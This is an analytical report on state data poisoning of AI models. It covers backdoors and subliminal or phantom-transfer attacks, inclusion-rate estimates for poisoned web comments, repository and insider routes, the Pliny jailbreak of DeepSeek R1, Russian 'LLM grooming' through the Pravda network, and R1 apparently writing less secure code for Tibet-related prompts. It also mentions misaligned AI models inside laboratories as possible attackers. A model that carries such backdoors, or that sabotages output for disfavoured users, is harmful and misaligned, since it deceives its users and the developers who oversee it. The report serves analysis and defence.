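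Researchers disagree about how far this applies in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. This is hard to settle for OpenAI's models because the company does not disclose the details of its fine-tuning service. The mathematical result does not depend on LoRA, but it covers only a single small step of training. Nature Asia notes that traits such as a favourite animal are simple, and that more complex ones need further study.

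If the effect does require a shared base model, it would be of little use against a rival that distils someone else's model. For example, a Chinese laboratory that trains its own model on Claude's answers does not start from Claude's weights. Developers who build on a popular open model are more exposed, because an attacker can download the same base model and use it to produce the poisoned training data.

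In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a related attack that works between different families of models. They had one model write short, ordinary-looking answers while favouring a target such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and then removed any visible reference to the target. Models from other companies became more likely to name the target as a favourite after training on these answers. The effect was erratic, with success rates in one model of 96% for Reagan but 12% for Catholicism.

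The share of poisoned data mattered here, unlike in most of the backdoor experiments. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 was about as effective as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, and both were 40% poisoned. This is probably because an opinion without a trigger affects the model's answers all the time, so clean examples counteract it. The main experiments used entirely poisoned datasets. A company that sells a laboratory a complete dataset could come close to that share, but somebody who posts pages on the web could not.

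### Frontier and military models

Good scores on ordinary tests do not rule out a backdoor. Of the findings on poisoned data, this is the most likely to apply to frontier models. It has held for pretraining and fine-tuning across models of quite different sizes, and it follows from how training balances clean and poisoned examples, so developers should expect it to hold for larger models too.

The fixed number is less certain. It may well hold for a simple backdoor in a frontier model, since larger models tend to learn more from each example. But frontier developers train on far more text than the 260 billion tokens in the largest test, and their post-training is much more extensive than in these experiments. Many also train on especially high-quality data after most of the pretraining, and Hu and colleagues say it is unknown whether poison would survive this later training.

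Military image classifiers differ from frontier language models in ways that could help or hinder an attacker. Armed forces may have relatively few labelled pictures of a rare weapon, so a few hundred poisoned ones could be a large part of the dataset. But the attacker would probably need access to the people or companies that collect and label the pictures. The trigger would also have to work from different angles and distances, and in bad weather. Seddik and Seddik tested small, standard images, so their results are weak evidence about drone video and no evidence about radar.

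A military language model built on a commercial or open model could inherit a backdoor from its base. The agent experiment suggests that clean fine-tuning might not remove it, but none of these studies tested a military system. The behaviours they planted were also much simpler than the sabotage a state might want. Hu and colleagues taught their agents one fixed command, and did not try to make a model insert subtle flaws suited to each program it writes. Training a model to give slightly worse military advice only during a real crisis would be harder still, because the model would have to recognise the crisis and adapt its advice. An attacker would probably need many more poisoned examples for that, and might still fail.

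## Could an outsider get poisoned data into a rival's training set?

In most of these experiments, the researchers put the poisoned data directly into the training set. An intelligence service would have to get it there from outside or find an insider to do it. The service could probably get some text into a rival's pretraining data, because developers collect web pages that strangers write and comment on. Post-training datasets are harder to reach, and military datasets are harder still.

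| Route | Access the attacker needs | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open web | An internet connection or a website | Most pages never reach the final training set |
| Public code and dataset repositories | An account, or control of someone else's | The developer has to pick that code or dataset |
| Labelling contractors and other suppliers | A job with the supplier, or control of it | Reviewers may reject the work |
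| Insiders | A job at the laboratory, or an employee's password | Access controls and colleagues |
| Closed military data | An insider, a supplier, a break-in or a way to fool the sensors | Outsiders cannot contribute |

The routes that need the least access also give the attacker the least control. Someone who posts on the web can't tell whether a developer will use the text, whereas an employee might be able to add it to the dataset directly.

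Poisoned web text could, however, spread to many supposedly independent models. In *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Staheli (2026) told the US-China commission that many American developers start from overlapping copies of the web, often from a single crawler. Staheli thinks leading Chinese laboratories have more control over their data. But they also train on American models' outputs, and could pick up biased answers that way.

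### Expired web addresses and Wikipedia snapshots

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that for $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular collections. In the one that lists about 400 million images, that is about 40,000. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses, and each developer who uses one downloads the images afresh. If the owner of an address lets it expire, someone else can buy it and put up different images, while the list stays the same.

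The paper's other attack targets Wikipedia, which regularly publishes snapshots of its articles. The snapshot process visits articles in a predictable order, so a vandal could make a false edit just before an article was copied. The snapshot would keep the false version even after an editor corrected the live article.

These weaknesses matter less for pretraining a modern language model. Common Crawl stores copies of the pages themselves, so buying a web address later doesn't alter the copies already collected. Wikipedia is also a tiny part of the training data, making up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the text collection used to train Olmo 3.

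### Comments on ordinary web pages

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, which appeared in July 2026, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues looked at the rest of the web. They estimated how likely a comment under somebody else's article or blog post would be to end up in a training set. Three things have to happen. The page must accept comments, the software that extracts text from the page must keep the comment, and the page must pass the developer's filters. Multiplying the three rates gives the inclusion probability:

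0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

To get 250 documents included, the number that planted a simple backdoor in earlier experiments, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages:

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left out of 190,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The page has comments | 3.4% | About 6,500 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | About 4,600 |
| The page survives filtering | 5.5% | About 250 |

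The attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages but post only about 6,500 comments, because most of the pages have no comment section and could be skipped. But the 3.4% counts pages where the team detected comments, and some of those don't let just anyone post. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429, or 23%, accepted comments from people without an account. An attacker who relied only on pages that don't require an account would have to try about 820,000 pages.

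The filters remove most pages but do little to single out malicious comments. Basic rules, such as those on length and repetition, kept 28.8% of pages, language filters kept 40.4% of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of what remained. The filters assess each page as a whole, so a malicious comment is more likely to pass if it appears under a good article. This also limits how much an attacker can gain by polishing the comment. When GPT-4.1 revised comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, the comments' survival rate did not improve significantly.

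To avoid harming real websites, Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments in stored copies of pages, and tested posting only on blogs they had set up themselves. Their estimate therefore does not account for moderators or most spam filters, and it assumes that a crawler visits the page after the comment appears. They tested only Olmo 3's published filters, and other companies' filters may be stricter or looser.

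Combining this estimate with the 250-document result probably makes the attack look easier than it is. The test comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the documents in the earlier experiment averaged about 1,700 tokens. If a model needs the same total amount of poisoned text, the attacker would have to try more than six million pages to get the required 8,400 or so comments included. Longer comments would reduce that number but might be easier to notice.

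Advertisements failed as a way to insert poisoned data, even though an advertiser can reach thousands of websites at once. The team examined more than a million ad slots in Common Crawl's copies of pages and found no text advertisements, because the ads load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the ads that appeared were in separate frames whose contents are hidden from the surrounding page, and none of the text the crawler could read came from an advertiser.

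Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. In the team's test, random characters meant to teach a model to produce gibberish survived rewriting in 1.2% of documents, and a trigger meant to unlock harmful answers survived in 6.7%. Plain claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%, so rewriting would stop crude backdoors much more reliably than propaganda. It may not stop subtler attacks either, since Draganov and colleagues found that their attack on fine-tuning data still worked after a different model had paraphrased every example.

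### Whether the comments would change a model

A comment that gets into the training set may not have a lasting effect. Graf's team trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with a little text that praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a new statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

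With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the smallest model favoured the promoted company 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did, and the largest did so 19.0 points more often. The team then trained the models on unpoisoned examples of instructions and answers, a part of post-training called instruction tuning. That cut the effect to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. Instruction tuning generally removed more of the effect in larger models, which is encouraging for developers, although even the largest model was tiny by current standards.

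The backdoor in the agent experiment survived clean post-training, but a general preference for Boeing has no trigger to protect it from clean examples.

Changing a large model's general preferences would also take a huge number of comments if the effect depends on the poisoned share of the training data. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a share of 0.001% shifted preferences by 11.2 points before instruction tuning and 2.3 after it. The same share of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens would be 59 million tokens, or more than a million comments of the length tested. With a 0.13% chance of inclusion per page, the attacker would have to try almost 900 million pages. Graf and colleagues point out that the attack may be easier in languages with less text online, where the same number of comments makes up a larger share.

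### The DeepSeek repository case

The best-known claim that someone has already poisoned a major model through public text concerns DeepSeek's R1. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher, publishes jailbreaks, prompts that get models to ignore their safety rules, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) reported in *Poison in the Pipeline* that R1 dropped its restrictions when a user told it to look up Pliny's work and free itself in the same way. They say this worked without a live internet connection and conclude that R1 had learned from Pliny's repository during training.

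If R1 had no internet access, retrieval can't explain the result. The model may have learned from the repository in training, but the prompt may also have worked on its own, since telling a model to behave as if it had no rules can be enough, especially if its safeguards are weak. Figueroa and Pliny do not describe trying the same prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's, which would have helped to tell these explanations apart. They also did not examine DeepSeek's training data, and they cite no confirmation from the company.

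The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports that Pliny used a similar trick on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, getting it to produce obscene lyrics by having its search tool find text Pliny had placed online months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks called this indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in material it reads while answering. Kevin Breen of the security company Immersive Labs told The Stack that breaking into Google's or OpenAI's training data would be very difficult, but that poisoning the outside sources their models consult would be much easier.

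Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, present the DeepSeek case as a successful backdoor planted through training data, but their only source is Figueroa and Pliny's post. Pliny verifiably published the jailbreaks, though nobody has confirmed the plausible inference that R1 trained on them and misbehaved as a result. Nothing suggests that a state was involved.

### Repositories of code, datasets and finished models

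Developers also download ready-made datasets and models. If they choose an attacker's upload, they may take all of it, rather than the few pages a web crawl happens to keep. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) examines three ways to attack AI agents through their supply chain: poisoning datasets, tampering with the environments where developers collect training data, and altering checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights).

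Microsoft published research on poisoned datasets and checkpoints in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that either can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor that researchers planted by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model. The technique requires no retraining, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). Editing a checkpoint is not data poisoning, since the training data stays the same, but it poses a similar danger to anyone who uses the altered model. Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents could detect such edits.

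The attacker still has to persuade a developer to download the poisoned item. Staheli reports that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and the security company Protect AI found potentially malicious code posted by accounts whose names resembled those of well-known AI companies. A popular dataset of instructions and answers would be an efficient target. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned examples were enough for an attacker to manipulate a model's predictions with a trigger phrase.

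An attacker can also take over a repository that developers already trust. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that in June 2026 someone used a contributor's compromised account to add malicious files to one of Microsoft's public code repositories. GitHub disabled 73 repositories in response. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that the files would steal login details from people who opened them in AI coding tools. The hackers wanted those details rather than influence over training data. The same access would let someone add poisoned code, but the code would have to go unnoticed until an AI developer collected it.

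### Contractors and insiders

A single worker at a labelling contractor might be able to write enough poisoned examples for a simple backdoor. In one fine-tuning experiment, 50 to 90 were enough. Someone who wrote five answers a day could produce 90 in under four weeks. The worker would still have to get them past reviewers, and the developer might use only some of them. A worker who answers questions written by other people would also have trouble getting a trigger into the questions.

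An attacker that controlled the whole supplier would avoid many of these problems. A front company could sell a laboratory good data for years and then poison one batch. If it sold simulated practice tasks, it could tamper with the automatic graders instead. *Insider Training* (Draganov, Bhongade et al., 2025) presents such an attack, in which a grader gives a model misleading rewards so that it learns to behave badly.

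According to the same paper, the most capable attackers are people inside a laboratory and misaligned AI models working there, because they have direct access to datasets and rewards. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, only copied files. Altering a dataset is riskier than copying it, because fewer employees are likely to have permission and the altered files remain where colleagues can find them. An insider could instead tell an accomplice which websites the laboratory collects and how it filters them.

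### Closed military datasets

Armed forces collect classified data such as drone video with their own sensors, store it on closed networks and restrict who can label it. To poison it, an attacker would therefore need an insider, a supplier or a way into the network.

An outsider could also try to influence what the sensors record. For example, a country might put decoys where a rival's drones often fly, hoping that analysts would label them as real vehicles and use the pictures for training. But the attacker wouldn't control the labels or know which pictures the rival kept, and no state is publicly known to have poisoned a training set this way.

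Armed forces still depend on outsiders for some of their AI. An attacker might introduce poisoned data through the employees of a company hired to label images, or through the public web if the military builds on a commercial or open model.

### What a state adds

Money matters least on the open web. Carlini's team needed only $60 for their image attack, and Pliny needed only a GitHub account to publish the jailbreaks. A state could better spend its money training its own models to test the style of the poisoned documents, since style made a big difference in the agent experiment.

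Control of publishers is a bigger advantage, because a state with its own news sites doesn't have to sneak text onto other people's pages. Overall, Olmo 3 kept one web document for every eighty collected. At that rate, a state would need about 20,000 articles to get 250 included, and probably fewer if they were well written. A large state news organisation could publish that many as part of its ordinary work. It could also keep them online for years, giving crawlers many chances to collect them, and propaganda networks could repeat the same claims elsewhere.

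A state may also be more willing than a criminal to wait for results. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator report that Dominick Romano, who discussed this kind of attack with other AI enthusiasts in July 2024, expected poisoned text to take about six months to affect a new model. An intelligence service could publish the text and wait through several generations of models.

The ability to recruit insiders is probably a state's biggest advantage over an individual. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional scenario set in 2028 in which Chinese operatives steal the passwords of engineers at an American laboratory, study its filters and flood public code repositories with poisoned code that will pass them. Knowing the filters may help less than this scenario suggests, since tailoring comments to Olmo 3's filters barely improved their chances of getting through. Knowing which sources the laboratory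 trusts most would probably be more useful.

Banerjee and Aarne also suggest that agents inside target organisations could plant the trigger. A lone attacker might poison a coding model but have no way to put the secret trigger phrase into a defence contractor's private files. An intelligence service with an agent at the contractor could plant it, although an agent with that much access might be able to sabotage the code directly.

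## Have states already tried to influence what models learn?

Governments have tried to influence what chatbots tell people. Israel pays an American company to do this, and leaked files show a Russian contractor planning something similar. But nobody has publicly shown that an intelligence service poisoned a rival developer's training set, and it is hard to tell whether any of the known efforts changed what a model learned.

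Many chatbots search the web while answering, so propaganda in an answer may come from a page the chatbot just found rather than from its training data. If a chatbot cites an article newer than its training data, it must have found the article by searching. Researchers can test what a model has learned by running it without a search tool or by looking for the propaganda in a public training corpus, but most of the best-known studies did neither.

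### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that copy material from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels, translate it automatically and republish it for dozens of countries. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the French government agency Viginum traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. TigerWeb's owner used to work for a company that built websites for the Russian-backed Crimean government. This evidence ties the network to a Russian company that serves Russian interests, but does not establish that the Russian government directs the network.

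In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, suggested that the sites were meant for software rather than people. Its report *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) introduced the term "LLM grooming" for publishing material in bulk so that large language models (LLMs) absorb or repeat it. The sites are hard for people to use, with no search function and pages that often fail to scroll. The site for the United States got 955 visits in December 2024, and half of the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer.

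That is suggestive, but the American Sunlight Project also offers two other possible motives: filling the internet with pro-Russian material, and making a claim look more believable by repeating it in many places. It says the network began in February 2023, soon after ChatGPT made language models famous, but NewsGuard dates the launch to April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. If NewsGuard is right, the operators probably did not build the network for language models, though they could have adapted it later.

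The usual figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, is also uncertain. The American Sunlight Project counted the articles on ten of the 97 sites, each over 48 hours in early 2025, and extrapolated to the whole network for a year. One Serbian-language site published more than half of the articles in the sample. NewsGuard and others later reported the estimate as the number published in 2024. The true number could well be higher, since the network's American site, which was not in the sample, published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. But many of the articles are copies or translations of one another, and developers remove exact copies before training.

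### What Russian operators say they want

John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, said at a meeting there in January 2025 that by spreading Russia's view of events, "we can actually change worldwide AI". He complained that existing models had learned from Western media, and he wanted to train models without that bias. The Pravda sites have spread some of Dougan's stories, but NewsGuard does not say that he runs the sites.

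Leaked files provide stronger evidence of intent. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) reviews 73 files from the Social Design Agency, a private Moscow company that the US Justice Department says took part in an influence campaign directed by the Russian government. In a plan for Germany, the agency said it had created 200,000 web pages and set a target of editing 100 articles a month and using them to "train" six AI platforms a month. A plan for Armenia proposed creating a copy of Wikipedia that accused a leading politician of made-up crimes, and hosting it on servers in Turkey to hide the Russian connection.

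Most of the files lack the agency's logo, but European officials and researchers told Baker and Bengani that they believed the files were genuine. The reporters also used internet records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the screenshots had existed. They found three copies of Wikipedia pages about Armenia, which the web host suspended in June 2026.

The agency may have used "train" to mean getting chatbots to find and repeat its articles. It probably didn't mean the word in its technical sense, because no outsider can retrain six companies' models every month, and a lot of the planning was about search engines. The files are good evidence that a contractor working for the Russian government wanted to influence chatbots, but not that it succeeded.

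### How often chatbots repeat the claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that had appeared on Pravda sites. It asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and the rest gave no real answer. NewsGuard counted an answer as repeating the claim even if the chatbot added a caution.

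Only 56 answers linked to Pravda articles containing false claims. The network copies all its material, so chatbots could have picked up the same claims elsewhere. The links also suggest that the chatbots got the articles from live search rather than from training. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated February 20, 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its audit on March 6, and no developer trains and releases a model that quickly.

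Academics ran a similar test in April 2025, reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, and got a much lower figure. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeating each prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported the false claim. Eight percent, including some of the same answers, cited a Pravda site, usually while warning that the claim was unverified or disputed.

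The two audits used different questions, which probably explains much of the gap. The academics took five of their prompts from NewsGuard, wrote five about very specific claims found on Pravda sites, and added three about broad claims that reputable media had already debunked. All 34 answers that cited Pravda came from the first two groups. The academics therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little reliable coverage. If only a Pravda site has written about a supposed laboratory in Armenia, a chatbot that searches for the laboratory will find that site.

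They also conclude that their results give little support to grooming, since successful grooming should produce Pravda citations on all kinds of subjects. That doesn't follow, because obscure claims should be the easiest to plant. A model has seen little that contradicts them, and a sensible propagandist would look for gaps to fill. The academics also used the chatbots' ordinary websites, which were connected to search engines, so their test could not show what the models had learned. It does show that people who ask ordinary questions about well-covered subjects are unlikely to get Pravda's version.

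Several groups ran larger or more specialised tests in 2026. The British think tank Demos examined AI models' answers about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda group under EU sanctions, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects chosen because mainstream media had barely covered them. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) studied what four AI search assistants told voters before Latvia's parliamentary election.

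| Test | Subject | Answers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims on Pravda sites | 450 | 33.55% repeated the claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | Kremlin claims, some obscure | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned group | 3,000 | About one in six supported the claim |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Contested claims with little coverage | 128 per model | About 70% repeated contested or false claims |
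| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | Latvian election | 18,263 | 34.6% of answers in Russian cited hostile-state sources |

These rates can't be compared to show a trend because they depend heavily on what the researchers asked. The 70% figure applies to subjects chosen for their lack of reliable coverage. The Latvian figure counts citations, and the answers were generally factual.

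The Latvian study is the most useful for judging the Pravda network, because it is by far the largest and its questions were about something voters might want to know. Pravda sites made up only 1% of the citations to hostile-state sources, and openly Russian state media and institutions made up most of the rest. The assistants cited hostile-state sources in 9.8% of English answers and 4.0% of Latvian ones, far less than in Russian, and the rate did not rise as the election approached. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants choose sources, rather than to a coordinated campaign.

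### Pravda pages in a training archive

Retrieval can't explain the presence of material in Common Crawl, the web archive that many developers train on. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found only 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site there in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny share of an archive that adds roughly two billion pages a month, but the network's material has clearly reached the first stage of building a training set.

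Those pages may not have reached a model. If developers kept them at the rate Olmo 3's developers kept web documents, about 500 of the 40,000 would remain, and perhaps fewer because so many are copies. Some developers also exclude the network on purpose. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers filtered out Pravda domains along with others under EU sanctions.

DFRLab also tested what a model had learned, using the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has had no post-training and has no search tool. The researchers gave it the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it could complete the text. They could not test Pravda properly this way, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and the network published most of its material after that.

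The test did work on a January 2023 article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. The model also reproduced a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN that had circulated on websites run by Chinese public relations firms.

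The model did not reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site in a different Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta may have filtered them out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. Common Crawl archived only empty pages from some of the Chinese firms' other sites, because those sites load their articles with a script that its crawler does not run.

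DFRLab's evidence supports the claim that at least one large model memorised some state propaganda, but not its broader conclusion that propagandists have already compromised LLM training data. The fact that a model can reproduce an RT article does not mean that it treats the article as true or will repeat its claims to a user, and a model needs some propaganda in its training data to be able to identify it. DFRLab also cites the finding that 250 documents can be enough to poison a model, but those documents relied on a trigger phrase, which the Pravda articles lack. The Pravda articles also have to compete with everything else about Ukraine in the model's training data.

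### Israel's contract

Israel's effort is better documented than Russia's, because US law requires companies that do publicity work for foreign governments to register and disclose it. In August 2025, Israel's foreign ministry hired Clock Tower X through the French public relations firm Havas Media, according to Sludge's *How Trump's former digital guru is shaping AI narratives about Iran* (2026). Clock Tower X belongs to Brad Parscale, who worked on Donald Trump's presidential campaigns. The contract calls for "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

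The contract was originally worth $6 million, rose to $9 million in December and had reached $46.5 million by July 2026, when the Quincy Institute's *Israel is paying millions to train AI chatbots* (2026) appeared. Not all of that money is for influencing AI. Responsible Statecraft reported that the original terms required at least 80% of the content to suit young people on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube. But most of the websites get only a few hundred visitors a month, and Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that he was using them to influence search results and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

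There is also some evidence that the websites work. Drop Site asked Perplexity, an AI search service, whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed one of Parscale's sites as its top source. This single answer shows that the chatbot found the site through search, but not how often this happens or whether Perplexity would have said the same without the site. Nobody has shown that any developer trained on Parscale's material, although the Quincy Institute's headline says Israel is paying to "train" chatbots.

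Every site carries a notice that Clock Tower X distributes the material on behalf of Israel, so the campaign is not covert in the legal sense. But a chatbot can repeat the argument without the notice, in which case its users don't see the disclosure.

### State media and what models learn

The best evidence that a state has influenced what models learn comes from ordinary state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) started with two collections of Chinese text: 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping.

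The researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus made from Common Crawl, for long passages shared with these articles. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share with matches ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the subject. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the matching documents.

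To test how such text affects a model, Waight and colleagues further pretrained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had been trained on little Chinese text. They made three versions, one trained on government-scripted news, one on other state-controlled news about the same subjects and from the same dates, and one on ordinary Chinese web pages. They asked each version about Chinese politics and compared its answers with those of the original model.

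After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect. After 64,000 documents, the version trained on scripted news denied that China was an autocracy and called it a democratic country, while the version trained on ordinary web pages still called it an autocracy.

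The researchers changed only the training text, so this does test what the model learns from it. The effect is probably not the same size in commercial models, which learn from far more Chinese text and do not get thousands of government articles in a row at the end of pretraining.

For commercial models, the researchers had only indirect evidence. They gave several models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state-controlled text, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly. They also asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Human judges, who saw both answers in the same language, found the one originally in Chinese more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions that were not about China, they chose it about half the time.

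The last part of the study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. In countries with little press freedom, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. In countries with a free press, the descriptions differed little or were slightly less favourable in the local language. This is a correlation, and people in unfree countries may also write more favourably about their governments out of fear, though that is a form of state influence too.

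The original tests used older models, but Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern across 38 countries for GPT-5.5. Messing, one of the study's researchers, found that newer models complete the state-media phrases at substantially higher rates. This may be only because better models memorise more of everything, but newer training methods have evidently not removed the state-media text.

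A government can influence what models learn without targeting AI. If it wants its citizens to read the official account of a party congress, it publishes the account for free and has hundreds of newspapers print it in nearly the same words. Censors remove the articles that disagree. Many independent newspapers charge for access, and some are suing AI companies to keep their work out of training data. A crawler that collects whatever is free will therefore collect a lot of the government's version. Waight and colleagues believe the influence so far has been unintentional, but warn that governments now have a reason to influence models on purpose.

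The effect should be strongest in languages with few other sources. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collects 118 million state media articles and estimates that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. A Uyghur speaker who asks a model about politics in Xinjiang may get an answer shaped by the Chinese government, even if the government never considered language models.

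### China's warnings about poisoned data

China also describes itself as a target. In August 2025 its Ministry of State Security warned that false data could corrupt AI systems and cause harm in finance, public safety and medicine. The ministry said that if 0.01% of training text is false, a model's harmful output rises by 11.2%. It raised the subject again in April 2026.

The number appears to come from an American medical study, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). Alber and colleagues, mostly at New York University, replaced a small part of a training corpus with false medical articles. The 11.2% figure is for misinformation about vaccines in a small language model, but the ministry presented it as a general fact about AI. The same share of false text about steel prices or Chinese history could have a very different effect on a large model.

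The August warning is better read as a statement of concern than as an accusation, since a laboratory result cannot show that anyone has attacked a Chinese model. Chinese marketing companies also produce misleading data. They sell "generative engine optimisation", which involves publishing promotional articles so that chatbots will recommend a client's products. Chinese media often call this "poisoning" AI, though it mostly works through search, as Parscale's websites do. If a Chinese chatbot starts praising an obscure product, a marketing company is much more likely to be responsible than a foreign government.

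### Flawed code from DeepSeek

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported results that raised the suspicion that a Chinese model might sabotage its users. In its tests, DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time when prompts contained no politically sensitive words, and 27.2% of the time when a prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable version on its own computers, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers could not have caused the difference.

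DeepSeek, or the Chinese government, may have trained the model to write worse code for disfavoured groups. CrowdStrike preferred a more innocent explanation, based on Chinese rules that require models to follow the party's political line. Post-training for that purpose may have taught R1 to associate words such as "Tibet" with something bad, which then affected its code. This is plausible because other researchers have found that narrow training can cause bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. A third possibility is that the training data contains worse code from projects connected with Tibet.

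The pattern doesn't look much like a planted backdoor. The backdoored agents described earlier never issued the attacker's command in ordinary tests without the trigger. R1 wrote flawed code fairly often even without the word "Tibet" in the prompt, and adding the word made the code somewhat worse. A saboteur would want a bigger difference, though one who cared mainly about avoiding detection might accept a small one. Researchers could narrow down the cause by comparing R1 with its base model. If the base model has the same weakness, political post-training can't be the cause.

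Even if DeepSeek did this deliberately, it would have done it to its own model, and the victims would be the people who used the code. It would not be a case of one state poisoning another's training data.

### Looking for a confirmed case

To confirm that an intelligence service had poisoned a rival's model, investigators would need to connect the service to particular data, show that the developer trained on that data, and show that the data changed the model. No public case meets all three conditions. The Social Design Agency's files come closest to connecting a service to particular data, but they do not identify any training set. There is reasonably good evidence that a developer trained on the RT article, but RT published it for human readers and nobody has shown that it changed the model's answers. Waight and colleagues showed that training data changed a model, but in an experiment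 they ran themselves.

In their testimony to the US-China commission, neither Staheli nor Lohn gave an example of a state poisoning training data. Staheli described weaknesses that a state could use, and Lohn's example of actual poisoning was Anthropic's countermeasure against companies that copy its models.

The lack of a confirmed case is only modest evidence that there has been no attack. A good backdoor would not show up in ordinary tests, most developers keep their training data secret, and a company that found poisoned data might prefer not to say so. Tracing the poison to a particular intelligence service would be harder than finding it. But leaks and indictments have revealed a good deal about how Chinese and Russian contractors work, including their prices and monthly targets. The leaked Russian plans for AI involve fake encyclopedias and search rankings, which are cheaper than a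 hidden backdoor and can affect a chatbot's answers within days.

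## What would a state gain or risk by poisoning a rival's data?

No government has announced that it poisons rivals' training data, but some people who work for the US military discuss the idea openly. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) lists data poisoning among a military's options for weakening an opponent's AI. Goldman is a cyber strategist at the National Security Agency.

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, makes a fuller case in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025). Conti argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the data used to train Chinese and Russian military AI, and that US law on covert action would allow it.

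### Conti's case for poisoning

Conti makes five main claims: rivals depend on AI, the United States can reach their data, it can confine the effects to military systems, it can deny involvement, and making a rival doubt its AI is useful in itself. Each claim is partly true, but they aren't very consistent with one another.

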